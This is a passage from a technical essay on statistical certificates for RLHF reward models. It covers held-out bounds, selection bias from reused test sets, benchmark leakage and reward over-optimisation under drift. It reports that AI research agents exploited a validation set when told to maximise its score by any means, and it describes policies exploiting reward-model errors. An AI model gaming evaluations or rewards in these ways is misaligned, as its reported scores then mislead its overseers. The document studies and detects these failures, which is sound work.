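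Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 per cent increases the number of comparisons needed only to about 1,400. By contrast, the same change in Xu and Raginsky's Theorem 3 cuts the permitted information at n = 50,000 from 2.9 nats to 0.05. Tightening the allowance to one point takes more comparisons, about 15,000.

As in the Xu–Raginsky bound, the subgaussian limit leaves some slack. Replacing it with the exact expectation for a coin that lands heads with probability r gives the binary-KL form,

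d(r̂‖r) ≤ ln(1/β)/m,

where d is the KL divergence between two coins, as before. The certified limit is the largest r that satisfies this inequality. It is never looser than Hoeffding's limit, and it is much tighter for accurate models.

| Held-out risk on 600 comparisons | Hoeffding limit | Binary-KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.400 | 0.399 |
| 0.28 | 0.330 | 0.326 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
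| 0 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

This certificate meets the first three of the four requirements. The developer can compute it in one pass over the held-out comparisons. It holds for the model actually trained, because the probability refers only to the draw of test comparisons. If a training procedure memorises coin-flip labels in one run out of 20, a developer who gets the bad run will see a held-out error near 50 per cent. The certificate is also not vacuous. If a reward model misranks 35 per cent of held-out comparisons, as the best models of Verhoeven and colleagues did on PRISM, 600 comparisons give an upper limit of 40 per cent on its error. That is 1 per cent of PRISM. The comparisons have to be independent, so a developer who collects rankings needs 600 prompts.

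The fourth requirement remains unmet, because a held-out test covers only the source of the test comparisons.

### The case for using every label

A held-out test uses up labels that could have improved the model. Lamb and colleagues make this a central argument for their description-length certificates, which use the whole labelled sample for both training and certification. The argument is strongest when labels are scarce. For example, holding out a tenth of Egida's 792 training examples leaves 713 for training and 79 for the test, which gives the test a Hoeffding allowance of 14 points.

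Foong (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, considered even smaller samples, of around 30 examples. The tasks were artificial and one-dimensional, so Foong could optimise both the prior and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound numerically. The resulting bounds were competitive with the Chernoff test bound (the binary-KL form above), but the sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees.

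Lamb and colleagues held out between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the training data for their safety judges, computed the binary-KL limit from the held-out part and compared it with the description-length certificate for the full training set. When the held-out share was very small, the certificate was tighter on all four datasets, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. As the share grew, the held-out limit became tighter than the certificate on three of the four.

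| Dataset | Training examples | Share at which the held-out limit became tighter | Examples in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | about 10% | about 80 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | about 10% | about 130 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | about 1% | about 290 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | limits within 3 points of each other | – |

With 50,000 comparisons, a size between those of Aegis and BeaverTails, the description-length certificate adds about 2.6 percentage points to the training risk if the update to the reward model can be described in 91 bits. For the same margin, a held-out test needs about 2,300 comparisons, less than 5 per cent of the data.

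A held-out test can also certify ordinary LoRA, which made fewer test errors than LoRA-GT but had only vacuous description-length bounds. If an ordinary LoRA judge misclassified 8 of 79 held-out examples from Egida, close to its actual test error rate, the binary-KL bound on its error rate would be 0.20, about half the description-length bounds for LoRA-GT.

Lamb and colleagues also used the certificate to choose between models. For the smallest Llama Guard, they trained nine versions of LoRA-GT and compared choosing the one with the tightest certificate against choosing the one with the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the data. The average test error was 0.217 when they chose by certificate and 0.209 when they chose by validation error. The largest difference was on Egida, where choosing by validation error led to a bigger adapter with a test error of 0.168 instead of 0.204. Choosing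 by certificate gave tighter certificates on every dataset, by 17 points on Egida, as expected from a rule that minimises the certificate.

The other argument for information-based bounds is that they link generalisation to simplicity. A held-out limit depends only on the error rate and the number of test comparisons. An adapter of a thousand bits and one of a million bits get the same limit if they make the same number of errors, so it cannot explain why one training method overfits less than another. Lamb and colleagues' certificates closely followed description length, and that relationship could help a developer design a reward model before collecting any labels. Description length is less relevant to the decision about a finished model. If both adapters misrank 28 per cent of a large held-out set, their sizes give little reason to expect different error rates on new comparisons from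 the same source.

### Choosing among finished reward models

A description-length certificate stays valid however long the developer searches for a good model, but a held-out certificate is valid only if the developer did not use the held-out comparisons to choose the model. In practice, developers train many reward models with different settings and keep the one with the lowest held-out error. On average, that error is lower than the model's true error, because the chosen model probably did well on those comparisons partly by chance.

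Mutual information is cheap and useful here, as in the earlier example of a choice among 20 reward models. In general, as Xu and Raginsky note, a choice among k models carries at most ln k nats, so the held-out error of the chosen model understates its population risk by at most

√(ln k / 2m)

on average. For 100 reward models and 2,000 held-out comparisons, this is 3.4 points. The developer knows both k and m, so there is nothing to estimate.

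The limit can be close to the actual bias. If all 100 models misrank 30 per cent of new comparisons and make their errors independently, the lowest held-out error among them will be about 2.6 percentage points too low. Real reward models tend to make similar errors, which reduces this bias.

Russo and Zou simulated a choice among 1,000 candidates, one of them truly better than the rest, and found that the selection bias also shrank as that candidate's lead grew. Suppose that one of the 100 reward models scores highest on 95 per cent of held-out sets and the others share the rest equally. The entropy of the choice is then 0.43 nats instead of 4.6, and the limit on the bias falls from 3.4 points to 1.0. But a developer with one held-out set doesn't know how often the same model would win on another, so a certificate has to use ln k.

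To get a guarantee for the chosen model itself, the developer can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of the k models with a failure probability of β/k. The allowance becomes √(ln(k/β) / 2m), which is 4.4 points in the example, compared with 2.7 for a single model fixed in advance. The same correction works in the binary-KL form. Suppose the adapter picked by validation on Egida had a held-out error of 0.168, the same as its test error. With nine candidates and 79 held-out examples, its limit would be 0.33, tighter than the 0.394 that Lamb and colleagues obtained by choosing the tightest certificate.

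The developer can also avoid the correction by splitting the 2,000 comparisons, using 1,400 to choose a model and the other 600 to certify it.

### Testing, adjusting and testing again

More often, a developer looks at the held-out error, changes the training recipe and tests again. Later models depend on earlier results, so the k models are not fixed in advance and the formula with ln k does not apply.

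Using held-out scores to build a new model can inflate its score more than using them to pick a model from a fixed list. In one simple attack, a developer makes 100 reward models that guess at random and tests each on 2,000 held-out comparisons. The developer reverses the rankings of any model that scores below 50 per cent, then combines all 100 by majority vote. By chance, each model then agrees with slightly more than half of the held-out labels, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined model scores about 57 per cent on the held-out set but 50 per cent on new comparisons. This 7-point gap is about twice the limit on the gap when picking one model from a fixed list of 100.

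The chain rule extends the information bound to this case. If Y₁, …, Y_k are the results that the developer sees, then

I(S;Y₁,…,Y_k) = I(S;Y₁) + I(S;Y₂|Y₁) + … + I(S;Y_k|Y₁,…,Y_{k−1}).

The final model depends on the held-out set only through these results, so it cannot carry more information about S than they do in total. Russo and Zou suggest that the analyst set a limit on this total in advance and count each result against it. How quickly the total reaches the limit depends on how detailed the feedback is. The table is for 2,000 held-out comparisons.

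| What the developer sees in each round | Most information per round | Limit on the expected bias after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model beat the best so far | 0.7 nats | 5.9 points |
| The error rate, to the nearest point | 4.6 nats | 15.2 points |
| The exact number of errors | 7.6 nats | 19.5 points |
| Which comparisons the model misranked | 1,386 nats | vacuous after one round |

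Some developers use the most detailed kind of feedback. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a pipeline that repeatedly tests a reward model on human-verified comparisons and looks for new training data similar to the comparisons it misranks. The verified comparisons also serve as worked examples for the language models that label the new data. This may be a good way to improve a reward model, but the verified comparisons can no longer certify it. The developers kept a separate human-labelled set for checking progress and did not let its scores influence the pipeline, so the formula for a fixed model could still apply to that set.

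In such a pipeline, the training data also depend on earlier results, which breaks the usual supersample argument. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, handle this dependence by summing conditional information over rounds.

Adding noise to the reported scores slows the loss of information. In a model with normally distributed estimates, Russo and Zou show that the error after k rounds can grow as √(k/m) when the analyst sees exact scores, but only as k^(1/4)/√m with suitable noise. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a practical method for reusing a held-out set and proves guarantees based on differential privacy and on description length.

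Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested AI research agents that repeatedly write training code and check the result on a validation set. One of the eight tasks was to train a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, with 160,000 comparisons for training and 5,000 for validation. Across the tasks, agents given one-bit feedback, which told them only whether each new model had beaten the best so far, did as well as or better than agents that saw the full score.

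Counting one bit per round overstates what these agents learned, because improvements are rare. There are about 14 million ways for the seventh improvement to occur within 50 rounds, or 16.5 nats, compared with 34.7 nats for 50 bits. With 5,000 validation examples and 95 per cent confidence, the allowance is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh to set a new record. The theorem applies only to losses between 0 and 1, so it would cover a reward model's ranking errors but not the log loss that the agents were minimising.

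The agents behaved differently when the experimenters gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on data the agents never saw. To detect this, Bertran and colleagues had one agent summarise the winning strategy in a short prompt, and a fresh agent try to reproduce the model from the prompt and the training data alone. Gains that came from exploiting the validation set disappeared in the reproduced model. The check caught every checkpoint that had exploited the validation set and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the others. It works better as a diagnostic than as a certificate, since a 32-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would still add 20 percentage points to the error bound on 5,000 examples.

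### Public reward-model benchmarks

Anyone who trains a reward model can test it on the same public benchmarks, and nobody counts the rounds of testing. A developer therefore has no valid value of k to put into the formula, which leaves open how much harm the reuse does in practice.

Experience in other fields is mostly reassuring about test-set reuse. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reviews studies that built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, but the studies attributed most of this to differences between the old and new images rather than to years of reuse. A common explanation is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best previous result, which, like one-bit feedback, reveals little about the test set.

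That explanation is weaker when a benchmark publishes several scores, as reward-model benchmarks do for chat, safety and reasoning, because a model can then set a record under many weightings of the scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that tracking the best of k adaptive submissions requires a test set that grows only as ln k when the number of criteria is fixed. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of ln k, the worst case requires a test set of order √k.

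Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria, using a version of the majority-vote trick. Each earlier submission sent every prompt to one of two existing models at random, and the final submission combined the earlier ones by vote. In one setting, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task whenever no earlier submission had beaten it on every task. The final submission then came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95 per cent of trials. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in just under half of trials. The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

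Even without any attack, the top score on a leaderboard is usually too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) split the tasks of 14 language-model benchmarks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The leader's score fell by 2.38 points on average, or by 0.73 after a statistical correction for luck. The bias would be about 1.4 times smaller on a full benchmark, because it has twice as many tasks as each half.

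For reward models, the evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that improvements on RewardBench, from about 80 to above 90, did not consistently carry over to newer benchmarks. The reward model LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.0 on RewardBench but averaged 67.0 on six other benchmarks, while the general-purpose Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.2 and averaged 68.5. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores are not independent.

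*RewardBench 2*, which uses new human-written prompts, reports that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Luck in choosing a winner can't explain a drop that large, because picking the best of 31 finished models on 3,000 comparisons adds at most 2.4 points on average. The new benchmark is deliberately harder, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 decided some of the correct answers in the original, which favours reward models that learned from GPT-4's preferences. They add that the best models already exceed 95 per cent on it, so further gains may come from overfitting to the benchmark.

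Leakage is a more direct threat than reuse. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that some publicly available base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked examples substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. If a reward model starts from such a base model, the test comparisons may have influenced its weights before the developer ran any tests. Counting rounds of testing does not correct for this. Six hundred private comparisons, collected after the developer has fixed the base model, avoid the problem.

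## What the bound says once the policy is optimised

Every bound so far, including the one from a held-out test, covers comparisons drawn from the same distribution as the preference data. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, which shifts the distribution of responses away from that data. The bound on memorised information still holds for the optimised policy, but the bound on the reward model's errors does not extend to the new responses.

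### Information that reaches the policy

Suppose that the starting policy, the prompts for optimisation and the random numbers are all independent of the training comparisons S. Then S can influence the final policy V only through the reward model's weights W, and the data-processing inequality gives

I(S;V) ≤ I(S;W),

however long the optimisation runs.

The developer can therefore apply the Xu–Raginsky bound to the policy itself. For example, the loss could be 1 when the policy gives the rejected response in a comparison a higher probability than the preferred one, and 0 otherwise. If the reward model carries 250 nats of information about its 50,000 training comparisons, the expected rates of this error on training comparisons and new ones differ by at most 5 percentage points.

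The inequality can fail if the developer has fine-tuned the starting policy on the preferred responses or reuses the comparison prompts during optimisation. In either case, the training set can influence the policy in ways other than through the reward model.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only responses drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A policy can still exploit the word-counting reward model, for example.

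### How drift loosens the limit

Let e_P be the reward model's error rate on comparisons from the original source P, and e_Q its error rate on comparisons from a new source Q, such as pairs of responses by the optimised policy. Let K be the drift, KL(Q‖P). The steps of the Xu–Raginsky proof, applied to the loss on a single comparison with Q and P as the two distributions, give

e_Q ≤ e_P + √(K/2).

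This is the Xu–Raginsky formula for ranking errors, with K in place of I(S;W) and n = 1. The drift is not divided by a sample size, so collecting more comparisons from the old source does not reduce the second term.

| Drift per comparison | Largest possible rise in the error rate | New limit if the old one was 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 5 points | 0.38 |
| 0.02 nats | 10 points | 0.43 |
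| 0.058 nats | 17 points | 0.50 |
| 0.5 nats | 50 points | 0.83 |
| 10 nats | 224 points | vacuous |

The formula cannot be much tighter without further assumptions. If the new source contains more of the comparisons that the reward model misranks, a drift of 0.023 nats is enough to raise the error rate from 28 to 38 per cent. The drift doubles when the policy writes both responses. Picking the better-scoring of two candidates, about the mildest form of optimisation, produces a drift of 0.19 nats per response and 0.39 per pair. At 0.39 nats, the formula allows the error rate to rise by up to 44 percentage points.

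Optimisation also tends to move the policy towards the reward model's mistakes. With a drift penalty of strength c, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/c) and rescales the results. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that an error of Δ in the difference between two scores therefore changes the relative odds of the two responses by a factor of e^(Δ/c). At c = 0.05, the setting in *RewardBench 2*'s training experiments, an error of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the overrated response relative to the other by about 22,000. In the Bradley–Terry model, the same error raises an even chance of winning to only 62 per cent. If the other response is better by more than 0.5, the error does not change the ranking.

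Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so the actual change depends on the method and the model. But the formula shows why population risk, which gives every comparison the same weight, is the wrong average. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes evaluating an optimised policy as a prediction problem on the starting policy's responses, with exponential weights.

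### Choosing the best of N responses

In best-of-N sampling, the simplest kind of policy optimisation, the starting policy generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting policy drifts from the starting policy by ln N − (N − 1)/N nats per response.

Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets a higher score than any normal response, and the reward model ranks all the others perfectly. It then misranks only the pairs that contain one normal and one worthless response, about 0.2 per cent of the total. The training and population risks are both 0.002, so the generalisation gap is zero.

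| N | Drift per response | Chance of returning a worthless response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 63% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 99.995% |

A certificate is still possible when N is small, because best-of-N sampling cannot make any response more than N times as likely as before. If a fraction p of the starting policy's responses are badly overrated, the chance of returning one is at most Np. To keep this chance below 5 per cent at N = 16, p must be below 0.3 per cent. A developer could show this with 95 per cent confidence by checking about 960 responses and finding none that are badly overrated. At N = 1,000, the developer would have to check about 60,000 responses. Annotators would have to judge each response on its own, since a preference label does not show whether a response is acceptable.

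A limit on ranking error can also guarantee something about the policy. Let ε be the probability that the reward model misranks two responses from the starting policy, judged against the correct ranking. According to the reward model's own scores, the best of N beats a fresh response with probability N/(N + 1), if there are no ties. Misrankings become at most N times as common when one of the two responses is the selected one. The selected response is therefore truly better with probability at least

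N/(N + 1) − Nε.

For ε = 0.05 and N = 3, this guarantees a win rate of 60 per cent. For the reward model that overrates one response in 1,000, it guarantees 91 per cent at N = 21 and nothing at N = 1,000.

The guaranteed win rate exceeds 50 per cent only if ε is below 8.3 per cent, but reward models misrank 28 to 35 per cent of held-out comparisons. Much of that error may be label noise, though. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, a noisy risk of 0.28 corresponds to a clean risk of 0.06, and the best of three responses is then guaranteed to win at least 57 per cent of the time.

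Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a more general result with the same measure of ranking error. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N sampling achieves the best win rate possible for a method that can only sample and score responses. When N is too large, it can still exploit the reward model's errors, so they add a penalty for responses that are unlikely under the starting policy. With the right penalty, the guarantee no longer weakens as N grows.

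The conclusion is less favourable when the goal is a high expected reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model by its mean squared error, ε², on the starting policy's responses. They compare the chosen response with those of a better policy, whose coverage coefficient C is the average ratio of its probabilities to the starting policy's. For any selection method, they prove that there is a problem where the expected true reward falls short of the better policy's by at least

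¼ × √(C × ε²).

For example, a policy that writes only the best thousandth of the starting policy's responses has a C of 1,000. If the typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be at least 0.079, about eight times the typical error. A low average error does not rule this out, because an error of 0.32 on one response in 1,000, with no error on the rest, gives a typical error of 0.01.

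Huang and colleagues also show that best-of-N sampling can fall well short of the best achievable expected reward, whereas Sriraman and Block find it optimal for win rate. These results are compatible because the measures differ. A policy that is slightly better than another on 99 prompts and much worse on the hundredth has a 99 per cent win rate against it, but can still have a lower expected reward. Sriraman and Block also show that a small ranking error does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward, so a certificate based on ranking errors cannot rule out rare, severe failures.

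### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the gold model) in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they held out a tenth of these. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against them.

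As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the improvement closely followed

d(a − bd), where d = √KL

and a and b depend on the reward model. By this formula, the improvement is greatest at d = a/2b and has disappeared by d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

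The gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as preferred, so label noise did not cause the decline in gold score. Gao and colleagues also considered whether the smaller models' scores equalled the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score and the noise were both normally distributed, selecting responses that a smaller model scored higher would always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the smaller model's score rose. The gold score fell, so the errors must have had some other structure.

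The study gives some support to held-out testing. Reward models with the same held-out loss seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, though Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak. More data clearly helped, but training for four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one pass.

Aouad and colleagues measured the effect of data more precisely in their own gold-model experiments. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0 per cent for a line in ln M and 80.3 per cent for a line in √M. The fits are therefore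 stronger evidence that the peak score grows slowly with M than that it grows as √(ln M).

Their theory explains this slow growth with the same inequality that produced the drift bound. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a drift of K nats can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit, because M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, and the best of 2M independent normal draws is on average at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean.

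Increasing the number of comparisons from 50,000 to 500,000 therefore divides the Xu–Raginsky bound on the generalisation gap by 3.2 if the mutual information stays the same. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the same increase raises the policy's achievable improvement by only about 10 per cent.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Accuracy on a fixed test is a good guide to a reward model's performance when optimisation is mild. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by using each to choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The drift was 1.8 nats per response. For that drift, the general drift bound would allow the error rate to rise by 96 percentage points, even if the policy wrote only one response in each pair. Reward models can therefore be much more reliable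 under mild optimisation than the worst case suggests.

Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. In another experiment with 17 reward models, low-scoring ones tended to produce worse policies, but all those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all, usually because they came from a different base model than the policy. A certificate for a reward model alone does not account for this mismatch.

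In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast between two language models that explain their reasoning before choosing a response. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, for example, their accuracies were 74.7 and 74.1 per cent. When each was used as the reward model for the same policy, the measured reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

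The two judges often differed in their reasons. When RRM-32B chose the right response on HelpSteer3, its explanation failed to match a reference explanation 59 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. It might, for instance, prefer a sympathetic answer because of its bullet points, which a policy can easily add without becoming more sympathetic. The evidence is limited because it covers only two judges and relies on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to assess their explanations. But no certificate based on ranking errors could have distinguished these judges.

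Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy also fails to measure how much the scores vary across the responses that the policy is likely to write. Reinforcement learning compares these scores, so if they are nearly equal, the policy receives almost no signal, even if their order is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores on each prompt, averaged over prompts. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

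To test this, they trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by a stronger reward model. The five differed in what share of the comparisons were between the starting policy's own responses. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the stronger model's scores without changing their order.

| Share of comparisons from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Variance of scores |
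|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Compressed perfect scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The fifth row shows that distribution shift can matter before optimisation begins. This reward model misranked 24 per cent of pairs from UltraFeedback but 41 per cent of pairs from the policy it was about to train. A certificate based on UltraFeedback would have been valid for that dataset but would have understated the error on the policy's pairs by 17 percentage points.

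After one pass of reinforcement learning, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow, so they do not mean that accuracy is harmful. The team says that the relationship varies between sets of models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because the policy has more time to exploit errors.

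### Reweighting the old comparisons

With enough comparisons from the original source, training finds the reward model that fits that source best. If no available reward model is perfect, a different one may be best for the responses the policy generates later. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that ordinary RLHF can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data and no generalisation gap.

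Their remedy is importance weighting. They multiply the loss on each old comparison by

w = (new probability of response a / old probability of a) × (new probability of b / old probability of b),

where a and b are the two responses. Comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce then count for more. The expected weighted loss on the old source equals the expected loss on the new one, so the developer needs no new labels.

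The same weights could in principle turn an old held-out set into a certificate for the new policy, but the set might have to be much larger. If the largest weight is w_max, the weighted loss ranges from 0 to w_max, and the Hoeffding allowance grows by a factor of w_max. A test that needs 600 comparisons without weights needs 600 × w_max² with them, or 6 million if w_max is 100. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove for the retrained reward model also grows in proportion to the largest weight.

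For language models, the weights can be very large. If the policy has made each of 200 words in a response 5 per cent more likely, the whole response is about 17,000 times as likely as before. A comparison between two such responses has a weight of about 300 million.

Ackermann and colleagues avoid this problem by raising the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their main experiments. A weight of 300 million then becomes 1.02. This makes training stable, but the weighted average no longer estimates the loss on the new policy's responses, so it cannot support a certificate. The method also requires the original policy's probability for every response, which a developer may not have for a public dataset.

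On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the method reached a win rate of 73.6 per cent against reference summaries after three rounds, compared with 62.9 per cent for ordinary training, according to a gold reward model. Much of this improvement may have come from another change. In each round, the team penalised drift from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with one random seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7 per cent.

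Another approach is to change which comparisons the reward model learns from. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) use information theory to split the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt. They argue that reward models which neglect the prompt generalise poorly to new kinds of response, and they use the response-only part to decide which comparisons to prioritise. Their method improved generalisation in standard evaluations, but it gives no error bound for the optimised policy.

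### Bounds for the whole pipeline

Tang and colleagues bound the difference between the reward measured during optimisation and the policy's true expected objective. Their bound adds three terms, which account for the limited number of prompts and responses, the shift away from the reward model's training data, and the clipping of the drift penalty.

The sampling term is manageable. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is about 0.026 at 95 per cent confidence with 50,000 prompts, one response to each, a penalty strength of 0.05 and clipping at 10 nats. The clipping term arises because developers often cap extreme values of the log-probability ratio that measures drift. It depends on how often the policy's ratio exceeds the cap and by how much, and more data does not remove it.

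The shift term is

√(1 + χ²) × √L,

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training source and χ² measures how far the policy's responses have moved from that source. The formula comes from writing the average error on new responses as a weighted average over old ones and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For best-of-N sampling from that source, the first factor is N/√(2N − 1). If the typical reward error is 0.05, the term is 0.14 at N = 16 but 1.12 at N = 1,000, which is vacuous.

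A developer cannot calculate this term from comparisons. L is the squared difference between the learned reward and the true one, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that preference labels usually do not reveal it. A certificate for ranking errors cannot replace it, because a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have the wrong scores. Their bound is more useful as a guide to which comparisons to collect, since collecting them close to the responses that the policy will eventually write reduces χ².

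*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic stability instead. A training procedure is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the result. The direct argument for differential privacy uses the same idea. The paper proves that the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of fixed features, and that the training prompts cover more and more of the feature space as n grows.

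However, n is the number of prompts, not comparisons, and the analysis assumes that the developer can observe the true reward, so there is no learned reward model that could overfit. The theorem is closer to having a program check each answer than to training on human preferences, and it does not guarantee against over-optimisation.

### Testing the optimised policy

A developer can avoid the drift problem by running the held-out test after optimisation. Suppose annotators compare the final policy's responses with the starting policy's on 600 new prompts and prefer the final policy's 60 per cent of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true win rate is at least 55 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation does not involve the reward model, the optimisation method or the amount of drift.

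Testing after optimisation also takes far fewer responses when the faults are rare and optimisation can amplify them. To show that at most 5 per cent of the responses selected by best-of-1,000 sampling will be badly overrated, a developer would need about 60,000 clean responses before selection but only 60 after it. If the developer then optimises the policy further, they need a new test.

Like the earlier certificates, this test cannot detect a bias that the annotators share. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case that is easier to detect, in which a reward model had learned to overrate apologies and the policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. People reading the responses would probably have noticed the growing number of apologies.

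Comparisons of the new responses can also be used to train the next reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of reward-model training and policy optimisation with a gold model. Over-optimisation became less severe over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after about three, and the problem never disappeared.
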